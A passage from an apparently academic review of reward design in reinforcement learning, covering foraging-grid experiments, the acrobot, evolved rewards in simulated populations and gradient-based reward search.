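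Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food where the agent has found it before. An agent that acts at random isn't misled by this, so it eventually reaches the right corridor. Adding a constant to the fitness-based reward would not help either, because this planner would still choose the same actions.

The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to neglected actions. The second weight has to be large enough to outweigh the food the agent wrongly expects. An agent that steps in and out of the same square repeats its actions every two steps, so each earns only about half the maximum. Meanwhile, actions in the other corridors become steadily more rewarding, and the agent soon moves on. The agent still needs some reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only when eating happened to be the neglected action.

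Most theoretical work on exploration rewards aims for an agent that explores less as it learns more. Here the agent has to keep exploring for its whole life, because it must find each new worm. In 1990 Richard Sutton used a similar reward so that an agent whose model assumed an unchanging world would still discover changes. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, notes that the advantages of novelty rewards are often unclear, but that a different reward can sometimes partly make up for what an agent cannot observe. The advantage is clear in this grid, because the agent can find the worm only by searching for it.

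Better memory would have helped the agent more than a better reward. An agent that keeps track of where the worm could be eats about 55% more often than the agent with the best reward, and this is the highest rate any agent could reach. After a meal in the top or bottom corridor, it walks five steps to the end of the middle one, where it finds the worm half the time. Otherwise it walks another five to the last corridor. Including the step for eating, this takes 8.5 steps on average. A search that starts from the middle corridor takes 9, so the overall average is 8.67 steps per meal, or 0.1154 meals per step.

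An agent that followed a fixed rule of visiting the three corridor ends in rotation would need nine steps per meal, whereas the agent with the best reward needs 13.4. This may be partly because that agent is also rewarded for walking into a wall or trying to eat in an empty square if it has not done so lately. But the rotation works only in this grid, while the reward depends on the agent's own history and could be used elsewhere. Tracking every possible hidden state can also take far more computation in a larger world.

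In their later article, Singh and colleagues report the same experiment with the same weights, but in lives of 10,000 steps. The agent ate 60.5 meals when it acted at random, 1.09 with the fitness-based reward and 408.7 with the best reward. The random results agree with the earlier ones. With the fitness-based reward, the number of meals per step is about 13 times higher than before. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the agent eats once or twice and then gets stuck, so its rate falls as the run gets longer. In the earlier experiment, it ate only about 1.7 meals in 200,000 steps.

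The result for the best reward is harder to reconcile. It amounts to 0.041 meals per step, little more than half the earlier rate, and neither paper explains the difference. A slow start would lower the average in a shorter life, but to account for the whole gap, the agent would have to go without food for roughly the first 4,500 steps, even though random actions lead to a meal every 165 steps. At either rate, the agent eats many times more often than it would by acting at random, but at the lower rate it eats only about a third as often as the agent that keeps track of the worm.

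### Places the model gets wrong

In the next two experiments, the agent again plans without a depth limit, but its model is wrong about one part of the world. The model predicts the agent's location, the food's location and the agent's hunger separately, and its prediction of the agent's next location does not depend on where the food is. One move in ten fails and takes the agent in a random direction.

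One world has a dark room in the middle with two squares that the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart. Worms appear alternately in the top-right and bottom-right corners. Because the agent's model combines experiences from both dark squares, it predicts that leaving the room will sometimes bring the agent out on the far side. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out where it started.

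The other world has a fan that always blows away from the worm. An action in the fan's square fails 95% of the time, and the wind then pushes the agent back. The model does not use the worm's position to predict the agent's movement, so it averages over winds in both directions and the fan's square seems passable. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push past the fan, although walking round would be quicker.

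Each candidate reward had three parts, including one for eating and one that depended on the model's recent errors. For each predicted outcome, the agent kept a running average of the error, calculated as 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, minus the probability the model had given it. Errors due to chance tend to cancel out. If the model gives a move a 90% chance of success and it succeeds nine times in ten, the errors are 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which add up to zero. But if the model gives the agent an even chance of coming out on the far side of the dark room and it always comes out on the near side, the errors do not cancel. The reward used the squares of these averages, so a negative weight made the agent avoid places the model kept getting wrong.

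But early in life the model is wrong about everything, so an agent that avoided all errors might never learn. The third part therefore rewarded actions the agent had rarely tried, and it shrank as the agent gained experience.

| Reward | Dark room, meals per step | Windy world, meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
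| Best found for the windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that goes round the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In both rewards, the weight was more than 0.2 for eating, close to −1 for errors and about 0.05 for rarely tried actions. Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. When Sorg and colleagues rounded the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, the agent still scored 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 in the windy world. This is modest evidence that a reward can suit a type of agent in more than one environment. But each world has one trap and a safe way round it. If the only route to food led through the dark room, a strong penalty for errors might keep the agent from eating.

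Repairing the model might have worked even better. In the windy world, the agent could learn to predict its movement separately for each of the worm's two positions, with only a slightly larger model. In the dark room, it could remember which side it had entered from. Sorg thinks an agent that remembered this would probably go through the room, so 0.0903 is a lower bound on what a better agent could achieve. He and his colleagues did not test either repair.

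### Coarse values and short lives

Sorg and colleagues designed the four foraging worlds themselves, so they also tested the acrobot, a standard problem from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The acrobot is a simulated two-part arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply force only at the joint between the two parts, and it has to swing the tip above a line that is one part's length above the fixed joint. It is scored on how many steps it needs to do this 50 times, so slow learning worsens its score.

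The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent cannot keep a separate Q-learning entry for each state. It groups similar states by dividing each angle and speed into k ranges. A larger k helps the agent distinguish states that need different actions, but it then learns more slowly and needs more examples.

The standard reward is −1 per step. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards that added a constant to a multiple of the tip's height h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. At every resolution, the best reward was about −0.1 + h. It reduced the number of steps except at k = 2, where the agent's values were too coarse to use the height. For many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than finding a better k.

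This comparison tests a new reward against only one direct remedy. The step size and starting values stayed the same throughout. In this kind of learner, changing the starting values has the same effect as potential-based shaping. Because the score depends on how fast the agent learns, starting values based on height might have produced some of the same gain.

The winning reward could also harm a more capable agent. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, but the attempt does not end until the tip reaches 0.5. An agent that could keep the tip between these heights would collect more reward by never finishing.

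In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, which varied the length of life, the best reward switched from worms to fish at a lifespan of 26,000 steps. An agent that eats worms earns at most 0.04 points per step. An agent that learns to fish needs about 12,000 steps to do so, and misses out on up to 480 points from worms in that time. It catches up with the worm-eater at around step 26,000, so it makes up the loss in about 14,000 steps of fishing. Fishing must therefore earn about 0.034 points per step more than eating worms, for a total of about 0.074 points per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps.

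Even at lifespans above 40,000 steps, where agents with the best fitness-based reward also fished, agents with the best reward overall stayed about 450 points ahead, roughly what an agent earns in 6,000 steps of fishing. We would expect a constant lead because both agents end up earning at the same rate, but one starts sooner. Over a long enough life, 450 points would hardly matter. In the hidden-food test, however, the agent with the fitness-based reward stays stuck, so it falls further behind with every step.

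### Features chosen to fit the limitation

As in Boxes, the search found only the weights for features that the researchers had picked by hand. Sorg and colleagues chose features that might offset each agent's limitation, so their experiments show that suitable rewards exist for several kinds of limitation, but not that an unguided search would have found them. A stronger test would give every agent the same long list of features and check whether the search picked neglected actions for the short-sighted planner and model errors for the agent with the faulty model.

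Sorg and colleagues recommend that engineers choose features this way, designing a reward by studying what the agent does badly. In his thesis, Sorg derived one reward mathematically from the agent's limitation instead of relying on intuition. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in but lacks the computing power to plan with all of it, so it plans with a simplified version and gets extra reward for visiting places where its uncertainty is high. Sorg proved that this leads to efficient exploration.

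In natural selection, no one analyses the agent to decide what it should find rewarding. The features in the foraging experiments are at least plausible candidates, because most of them depend on the agent's past actions or the accuracy of its predictions, and an animal's nervous system could register these in any environment. Singh and colleagues make this point about the reward for neglected actions. For such a reward to evolve, a nervous system would still have to keep this kind of record, and a mutation would have to make it rewarding.

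Most of the experiments also kept the agents' other settings fixed. Sorg considers this enough to demonstrate the principle, but a designer with the resources to develop a new reward could usually use them to improve something else.

### A better reward or more computing time

Bratman and colleagues compared these alternatives in 2012. One agent used all its computing time to plan with the fitness-based reward. The other used some of its time to adjust its own reward during its life, based on how well it scored, and the rest to plan. For each limit on computing time per decision, they compared the best version of each agent that fit within the limit. Versions differed in how far ahead they planned and, where planning relied on simulations, how many simulations they ran.

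One of the two main methods for adjusting the reward gradually changed its weights. The other tried 125 combinations of weights, keeping each for a while because a reward can take time to affect the score.

The first test used a small grid with three corridors. Every corridor always had food worth 0.01 points at its end, and one also had a worm worth 1 point. An agent that adjusted its reward and looked five steps ahead scored higher than one that looked equally far with the fitness-based reward, but it also used more computing time. When both had the same computing time, adjusting the reward was better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, planning further ahead was better, and an agent that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally with the fitness-based reward.

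The other small worlds used planners that simulate possible futures, such as UCT:

| World | Model | When adjusting the reward was better |
|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging grid | Accurate, given in advance | Below about 8 ms per decision |
| Larger foraging grid | Learned | At all times tested |
| Grid with dark rooms | Wrong, given in advance | Below about 2 ms |
| Grid with dark rooms | Wrong, learned | At all times tested |
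| Taxi | Given in advance | Below about 4 ms |

These results address the objection that the earlier experiments ignored the effort of finding a reward, and part of the objection about fixed settings. But when the agent was given a model in advance, enough extra planning always removed the benefit, even in the grid with dark rooms, where the model was wrong.

The results with learned models look stronger, but differences in how the agents explored might explain them. Bratman and colleagues attribute the results partly to rewards that made the agent explore and so learn a better model. The agent with the fitness-based reward explored by taking one action in ten at random. More systematic exploration might have improved its model too, without a change of reward.

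In the taxi world, the agent has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Switching between rewards during the task helped. For example, the agent could reward itself for reaching a particular square and then, once there, for having the passenger on board. A method that looked for a single reward did badly, because no one reward was much use for the whole trip. When the agent had to learn its model, the switching method also did badly, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing while the agent was learning which rewards to give the planner.

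The largest test was Othello, on boards of 36 and 64 squares, against a fixed opponent that used UCT. When both agents planned 25 moves ahead with 500 simulations, the one that adjusted its reward took nearly twice as long per move as the other. It still did better when Bratman and colleagues gave both agents the same time, because a good reward let it play well with fewer and shorter simulations.

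However, only one of the agents learned during the 30,000 games of each trial. It adjusted its reward and gradually found out which squares were worth holding, while the other agent used the same method of play throughout. The other agent could have spent the same time learning scores for the positions at the end of its planning tree. In Sorg's Othello tests, a general reward was better than such scores when the agent looked 16 moves ahead, but not when it looked 2 or 32 moves ahead. The comparison at equal computing time is therefore stronger evidence for learning which positions are good than for putting that knowledge into the reward.

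## Evolving populations: genetic search and simulated birth and death

Most of the experiments so far used a list of candidate rewards and averaged each candidate's score over many lives. In natural selection, new rewards instead arise as random changes to old ones, and each individual tests its reward in only one life, so luck can affect the result.

Luck alone eliminates most improvements. Suppose each agent leaves one surviving offspring on average, the number varies by chance (as a Poisson distribution), and a mutant reward raises the average to 1.1. The probability q that the mutant's line eventually dies out then satisfies

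q = e^(−1.1 (1 − q)), which gives q ≈ 0.82

More than four in five such mutants disappear, although their reward is 10% better. A population can still acquire the improvement if similar mutations keep arising. Several groups have simulated evolving populations, so we can see which rewards spread.

### Inherited evaluations and inherited actions

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as its only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Agents that ate enough could reproduce, and those that ran out of energy or health died. No program scored the agents, and a population succeeded if it did not die out.

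Every agent inherits two small neural networks, which turn what it senses into an output through a set of adjustable weights. The agent uses the action network to choose a move and the evaluation network to rate its current situation with a single number. Learning during the agent's life changes only the action network. If the evaluation rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations, and if the evaluation falls, less likely.

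Suppose the evaluation is 0.4 when a plant is three squares to the north and 0.6 when it is two squares away. An agent that happens to step north sees a rise of 0.2 and learns to approach plants. An agent whose evaluation rises near carnivores learns to approach carnivores and will probably leave few descendants.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning survived better than populations with only one of them. They published no significance tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps:

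| Population | Average survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither, with random moves | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Populations with both learning and evolution came first again, but they lasted only 61 steps longer than those with learning alone. The learning-only populations inherited nothing, so selection could not have shaped their evaluation networks. They still lasted 109 steps longer than populations with fixed networks, about two thirds of the gain from learning and evolution together. Learning may have helped them just by changing what the agents did. Ten collisions with a wall are fatal in this world, so an agent soon dies if its fixed network keeps walking it into walls.

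Evolution alone did worse than random movement, which selection can't easily explain. But 2,000 steps give selection little time to have an effect, and Ackley and Littman's longest simulation ran for more than 3 million steps.

Changing the design of the agents made a bigger difference than adding evolution. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. These populations survived for 1,277 steps on average with evolution and learning, and for 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they outlasted the populations with neural networks that both evolved and learned.

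### A value function without a reward

The evaluation network has often served as an early example of an evolved reward, but it works more like a value function. In the rebuilt version, an agent whose senses register x_{t−1} before a move and x_t after it learns from the signal

E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1})

where E is the output of the evaluation network. This is the formula for potential-based shaping, with E as the potential, no discounting and no other reward. The total over a life is therefore just the last evaluation minus the first. An agent that tried to maximise this total would care only about the situation in which its life ended.

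Ackley and Littman's agents avoid this problem because they respond to each change in evaluation as it happens. They treat a rise as a sign that the last move was good, just as an agent that learns values treats a rise in value. In Singh and colleagues' terms, evolution has given them a value function but no primary reward. Unlike an ordinary value function, this one doesn't improve with experience, so any errors it starts with last for the agent's whole life.

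The simulation therefore shows that selection can provide a signal for learning, but it is only indirect evidence about primary rewards. A primary reward such as a liking for food leaves each animal to learn which places lead to food, whereas an inherited evaluation network has to rate those places from birth.

### When instinct takes over from learning

Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far past their original time limit. Early in the run, agents inherited an evaluation that rose near plants, but they had to learn to approach the plants. Over many generations, the inherited action networks came to include this behaviour, so later agents approached plants from birth.

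This change is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. *Learning and evolution* summarises his argument that learning speeds up evolution because individuals with imperfect inborn behaviour can survive by learning what they lack. Learning takes time, so a descendant that needs less of it has an advantage. Selection can then gradually replace the learned behaviour with an inherited one if the best behaviour stays the same over the generations. This was true in Ackley and Littman's world, where plants were always worth approaching, and in the first corridor, where going right was always the best policy.

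Once agents behave well from birth, a poor evaluation network does less harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because good inherited actions protect bad evaluations from selection. Mutations can then accumulate in the evaluation network without greatly reducing how many offspring the agent has.

The inherited evaluations of a population that has long lived in a stable world may therefore be a poor guide to what helped its ancestors learn. Selection maintains a useful reward only as long as individuals depend on it for learning. Singh and colleagues ruled out both effects by starting every agent with an almost blank Q-table, so its behaviour had to come from learning.

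### Breeding programs that compute reward

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, evolved rewards in physical robots. The robots had built-in rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging from battery packs and mating, which meant exchanging program settings with another robot. Evolution could add rewards for seeing a battery pack or another robot. Each robot learned to increase these added rewards, subject to keeping the built-in ones above set levels. The evolved rewards led robots to approach battery packs and each other.

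The constraints keep a robot from staring at a battery pack until it runs out of power. They also limit what the experiment can show about selection, because the learning method already protects the robot from some harmful rewards. Niekum adds that Uchibe and Doya explored only shaping rewards.

Niekum's own search had no such restriction. It used PushGP, which evolves programs made of simple instructions that put values on a stack or operate on the values at the top. For example, the program "hunger, thirst, add, −0.05, multiply" puts two sensor readings on the stack, adds them and multiplies the sum by −0.05. If each reading is 1 when the agent has that need and 0 otherwise, the reward is −0.1 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty and −0.05 when it is only one of them. A mutation could create a different reward function by changing the number or replacing "add" with another instruction.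 In Hungry-Thirsty, including the agent's position as an extra input slowed the search until about the tenth generation but was useful in the end.

The fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), tested this method on three kinds of problem: a range of environments that stayed the same during an agent's life, environments that changed during it, and short lives. In Hungry-Thirsty, the evolved programs raised fitness by a statistically significant but apparently small amount when the environment stayed the same, and by more when it changed or lives were short. This fits the theory and the results in Boxes, where the case for a new reward was stronger when food appeared only in the second half of life.

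Genetic programming resembles evolution more in how it produces new rewards than in how it selects them. It tests each program in a range of environments before keeping or discarding it, so a good reward is less likely to disappear because one agent was unlucky. It also selects directly for the researchers' measure of fitness.

### Selection by birth and death

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the central score. Their agents move about a walled two-dimensional area and eat the food they touch. Eating adds energy, while living and moving use it up. At every step, an agent may die, with a probability that rises with age and falls with energy. It may also have a child, and this becomes more likely as its energy rises, up to about 1 chance in 2,500 per step. The parent gives the child 40% of its energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward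 function:

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Both weights start near zero, so the first agents have almost no preferences. Each newborn starts with a random neural network for choosing actions and has to learn how to behave. Children inherit none of what their parents learned, so the Baldwin effect cannot replace reward with instinct the way it did for Ackley and Littman's agents.

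Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) had used a similar scheme in which the agents decided when to reproduce. In both schemes, births and deaths are separate events, so the population can grow, shrink or die out. Kanagawa and Doya set the agents' energy losses at levels that all ten test populations survived. When they raised the energy lost through movement by half, five populations died out, and when they doubled it, all ten did.

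The main simulations lasted about 10 million steps. In the baseline world, this was enough for 300 to 400 generations, with usually 130 to 150 agents alive at a time. Kanagawa and Doya ran each of these worlds five times:

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Meals per 1,000 steps | Evolved weight for food | Evolved weight for movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
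| Larger area | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, somewhat lower than in the baseline |
| Smaller area | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food near the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Little change | Little change |
| Food that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Similar to the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Selection thus produced a liking for food without anyone defining fitness. The sizes of the weights are weaker evidence of selection, however, because mutations can be very large. Kanagawa and Doya drew them from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, and the sum of n such mutations has a scale of 0.02 × n. After 350 generations without selection, any given weight would therefore be more than 7 from zero in half of all lines, if the simulation did not limit weights to between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya simulated random drift for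 comparison, and the weights gradually spread towards the limits in all directions.

The sign of the food weight is better evidence of selection. If chance alone decided it, all five baseline runs would have positive weights only one time in 32. The slightly negative weights for movement also suggest selection, since drift would probably have carried them further from zero over hundreds of generations. The strongly positive weights in the other two runs could result from either selection or drift.

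Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns explore. An agent in the baseline world eats only about once every thousand steps, so a newborn rewarded only for food may wait a long time before it has anything to learn from. If movement is also rewarding, the newborn gets a signal at every step. But this reward lasts for life, whereas a shaping reward would lose its effect as the agent learned. Once the agent has learned to find food, the movement reward leads it to waste energy.

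When food moved between corners, this drawback seems to have outweighed the benefit. A harsher world is unlikely to explain the negative weights there, since agents lived about as long and ate about as much as in the baseline. Kanagawa and Doya think that learning matters more when food is unevenly spread, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

The weights changed little in the two easiest worlds. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because almost any agent could find enough food. There were probably also far fewer births, because agents lived much longer and the population could not exceed 200. Fewer births mean fewer mutations, which would slow both selection and drift.

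Rewards for other foods varied more. In one world, some of the food gave only a fifth of the usual energy, and the reward for it ranged from negative to positive. Another world contained a poison that reduced the agent's energy (by 0.4 units in one passage of the paper and 0.6 in another). In most runs, agents evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food.

Kanagawa and Doya point out that a dislike of poor food can help an agent concentrate on better food. A liking for poison is harder to justify, but it may have done too little harm for selection to remove it, since poison was much rarer than food. One could test this by putting agents with opposite rewards for poison into the same population and seeing which left more descendants, but the original runs do not include this test.

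They also do not compare the evolved rewards with a fitness-based one. A simple fitness-based reward could be positive for each gain in energy and negative for each loss, since energy makes births more likely and deaths less likely. The evolved rewards with a large weight for food and a slightly negative one for movement closely resemble this. Only the runs with a strong reward for movement clearly depart from it, and nobody has shown that the agents in those runs were fitter.

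### Fear of predators

An animal cannot learn from a fatal attack. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example of the swamp, this made an inborn fear of snakes useful. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested the idea by adding predators to their simulation. Prey eat food, predators eat prey, and the rewards of both species evolve. The prey's reward is

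w_eat × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of nearest predator)

Closeness runs from 0, when the agent detects nothing, to 1 on contact. A negative w_pred works as fear, because the prey loses reward whenever a predator is near, so it can learn to turn away from predators during encounters it survives. A positive w_prey makes being near other prey rewarding.

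The two closeness rewards can easily outweigh the reward for eating. With one new food item every two steps and about 350 prey, each prey eats at most once every 700 steps on average. If w_eat is positive and w_pred is equally negative, ten steps in contact with a predator cancel the reward for one meal.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times, for around 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. Both species evolved a reward for food. Prey also evolved a reward for movement and, in most runs, a reward for being near other prey. Fear of predators evolved less consistently. In two of the five runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for being near predators, along with a strong reward for being near other prey.

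In one run, the population split into two family lines about halfway through. Members of the first had a mostly positive reward for predators and stayed in larger groups. Members of the second feared predators, turned away from them more sharply and spent more time alone. The fearful line became the larger of the two between 8 and 9 million steps, but both survived for millions of steps.

A liking for predators may do little harm to an animal that stays in a large group. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping made it less necessary for individuals to avoid predators, and that a strategy can do well partly because it differs from what most of the population does. If so, the best reward function for one individual depends on the reward functions of the others, a dependence that the definition of the optimal reward function leaves out.

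Chance could also explain the differences between runs. We estimate that without selection, mutations in this simulation would typically move a weight by about 20 in either direction over 500 generations. Most of the fearful prey in the divided population had weights between −40 and 0, so neither the size of their fear nor the split between the runs is strong evidence of selection on its own.

The comparison between different predators is more convincing. Kanagawa and Doya varied the angle within which a predator could catch prey with its mouth. When this angle was wider, prey evolved stronger fear of predators and a stronger liking for one another, while their reward for food became weaker. Reducing the food supply had little effect on fear but made prey less fond of one another, perhaps because neighbours compete for food.

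A further test replaced the predators with pitfalls. An agent that touched a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss for prey that normally need 20 to 30 units to reproduce. Agents could evolve a reward or penalty for being near pitfalls, but they did not evolve a fear of them. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators that actively hunt played an important part in the evolution of fear. But unlike predators, pitfalls stay still and do not kill outright, so the experiment does not show which difference matters.

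### Parents who pass on what they learned

In all these populations, an agent's experience leaves its inherited reward unchanged. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let experience change it. His simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world with plants that also evolve. They can eat, move, process inedible fruit and give things to one another. An Ent's reward has many weighted parts. The Ent inherits the weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each part will bring over time.

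When an Ent becomes a parent, it passes on its weights and expectations, both updated from its own experience. Bailey then confronted the population with changes that threatened its survival. The Ents gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, increased beneficial behaviour and responded suitably to new objects.

Useful changes can spread faster this way than by mutation, because they don't have to arise by chance. But biological inheritance doesn't normally work like this, and Bailey compares the process to cultural inheritance. His results show that rewards can keep adapting without an outside score if parents have a good rule for updating them. Bailey supplied that rule, so we learn less from the experiment about what mutation and selection could achieve.

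### A reward for spreading genes

If a simulation tracks every agent's genes, it can also reward agents directly for reproductive success. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. They argue that evolving a reward function is slow and computationally demanding, because testing each change requires a new round of learning. Evolved rewards also keep becoming outdated, because each agent's environment includes other agents that are evolving too. A reward tied to the survival of genes would still serve its purpose however the other agents changed.

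Let k(i, j) be the proportion of genes that agents i and j have in common. At every step that agent i is alive, it receives

r_i = Σ_j k(i, j)

The sum runs over all living agents, including agent i, for which k is 1. If an agent's only relatives are two children that each share half its genes, it gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 per step. It therefore gains by surviving, having children and keeping relatives alive.

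An agent rewarded only for what happens during its life would have no reason to prepare for what happens after its death. Abrantes and colleagues therefore add a final reward when the agent dies, equal to the discounted total of the same sum over all later steps. Calculating this reward exactly would require running the simulation far into the future, so their learning method estimates it from the value functions of the agent's surviving relatives, which already predict how well their shared genes will do.

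In the first test, five families of agents lived on a grid. Agents collected food, used one unit of it per step and could attack their neighbours. An agent that killed another took half of the victim's food. An agent of fertile age with enough food produced an exact copy of itself, so all members of a family had the same genes and shared none with other families.

The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met, including relatives. As they became better at finding food, they started to reproduce, and violence within families rose because relatives met more often. They then learned to spare their relatives. In the last stage, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them.

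The reward explains this sacrifice. Suppose an old agent has five steps left to live, and its food would let a young relative produce a child that lives for fifty. Before discounting, staying alive adds at most 5 to the family's total, while the child adds 50. An agent rewarded only for its own survival would never gain by letting itself be eaten.

Abrantes and colleagues then compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries randomly varied policies and shifts later attempts towards the better ones. CMA-ES scored policies by the number of family members, which is nearly the same goal, but it did not learn from events within each life. Agents trained with the evolutionary reward formed larger populations, lived longer and had more offspring. When the best two families from each method shared a world, those from CMA-ES quickly died out.

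CMA-ES was a weak baseline here because its designers did not intend it for worlds in which other agents also change. More importantly, it searched for policies rather than reward functions, so the result does not show that a reward for spreading genes beats an evolved liking for food or fear of predators. The result does support learning from detailed feedback over judging a policy by its whole lifetime, as in Sutton and Barto's example of noughts and crosses.

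In a second test, agents reproduced sexually. Each agent had 32 genes, and each child received half its genes from each parent, so relatedness could take 33 values from 0 to 1. All agents used the same policy, which gradually learned to keep more of the original genes in the population. Agents seemed to find mates by gathering in one part of the map when they became fertile.

No animal could calculate this reward, because it depends on the exact genes of every living agent and on the fate of relatives after the agent's death. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that it is possible only in a simulation, where the reward can come from outside the agent. Their agents also have unusually good information for choosing actions. Each one senses the age, health, stored food and relatedness of every agent in the 5 × 5 squares around it, as well as its own position, the size of its family and the size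 of the whole population.

The agents also have much more time to learn than an animal does. Their policies carry over from one training episode to the next, so a newborn does not have to learn from scratch, as it does in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. The theory of Singh and colleagues predicts that a fitness-based reward will do comparatively well under these conditions. Abrantes and colleagues claim only that their reward is aligned with fitness, and say it may not be optimal.

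Despite these advantages, they did not always use the reward in its original form. They used a version that gave more frequent feedback in the second test, to speed up training, and in the run that ended in sacrifice by old agents.

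## Rewards found by gradient descent and by language models

The candidate rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, Boxes and the foraging worlds had at most seven adjustable numbers. A neural network that calculates reward from a video image can have over a million, too many to try every combination. In this work, a task score, such as points in a video game, takes the place of fitness. If the score changes smoothly with the network's numbers, the search can use calculus to find, for all of them at once, whether a small increase in each would raise or lower the score. It then moves every number slightly in the better direction and repeats. This is called gradient ascent, or gradient descent when the aim is to reduce an error.

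### From reward to plan to score

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied the method to agents that plan. The reward determines the values of the agent's plans, those values determine how likely it is to take each action, and its actions produce the score. Each of these stages has to change smoothly, so the agent doesn't always follow its best plan. It takes action a with probability proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of the best plan that begins with a. A larger τ makes it favour the best action more strongly.

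Suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor gets a reward of w for each step to the right and nothing for eating. It looks two moves ahead, discounts the second by 0.95, and starts with w close to zero, so it goes left or right with about equal probability. The best plan that begins with a step right is worth w + 0.95w = 1.95w, and the best plan that begins with a step left is worth 0.95w. With τ = 1, the slope of the probability p of going right is

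dp/dw = p(1 − p)(1.95 − 0.95) = 0.25

The agent can calculate this slope as it plans, because the value of each plan is a sum of rewards. It still has to learn from experience whether going right is a good idea, so it keeps a fading record of how w affected its recent choices. At every step, it first multiplies the old record by, say, 0.9. A freely chosen step to the right then adds 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a step to the left subtracts 0.5.

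If the agent takes four free steps to the right and then eats, these steps contribute 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 1.72. With a step size of 0.01, the meal raises w by about 0.017. The last steps before a meal are mostly to the right, so w tends to rise. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this procedure settles on a reward that small changes cannot improve, although a very different reward might be better.

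In the foraging world with three corridors, all the agents began with a fitness-based reward, which some adjusted and others kept. Adjusting the reward helped the agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead, but not those that planned six, which was always far enough to reach the food. When the agents could not see the food from a distance, those that kept the original reward did worse with planning than without it, and adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth.

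Some agents had a separate reward for every action in every situation. Sorg and colleagues proved that a reward this detailed can produce any policy, however poor the agent's model. Such a reward can store the right behaviour directly, so any improvement it brings is weak evidence that the agent needed a better goal. In one test the model left out the walls between corridors, and the agent that learned fastest ignored the model and took the actions with the highest immediate reward.

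A better test used a more compact reward, based on how recently the agent had visited a place or acted there. With this reward, agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best possible score, and reached it faster than with the detailed reward. The agents adjusted their rewards within a single life, so any food they missed while searching lowered their scores. The comparison leaves out the separate runs that Sorg and colleagues used to choose the step sizes. It also leaves out the extra computing time, which Bratman and colleagues later counted for similar agents.

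### Differentiating through learning

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn a policy without a model. One neural network chooses the actions, and another calculates an extra reward, which the agent adds to the task score. After playing for a while, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more of the combined reward. The method then estimates how changes to the new policy would affect the task score alone, and traces that effect back to the reward network. For a policy weight θ, which becomes θ′ after the update, and a reward weight η, the chain rule gives

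d(score)/dη = d(score)/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The second factor describes how the reward affected what the agent learned, and the first describes how that learning affects the score.

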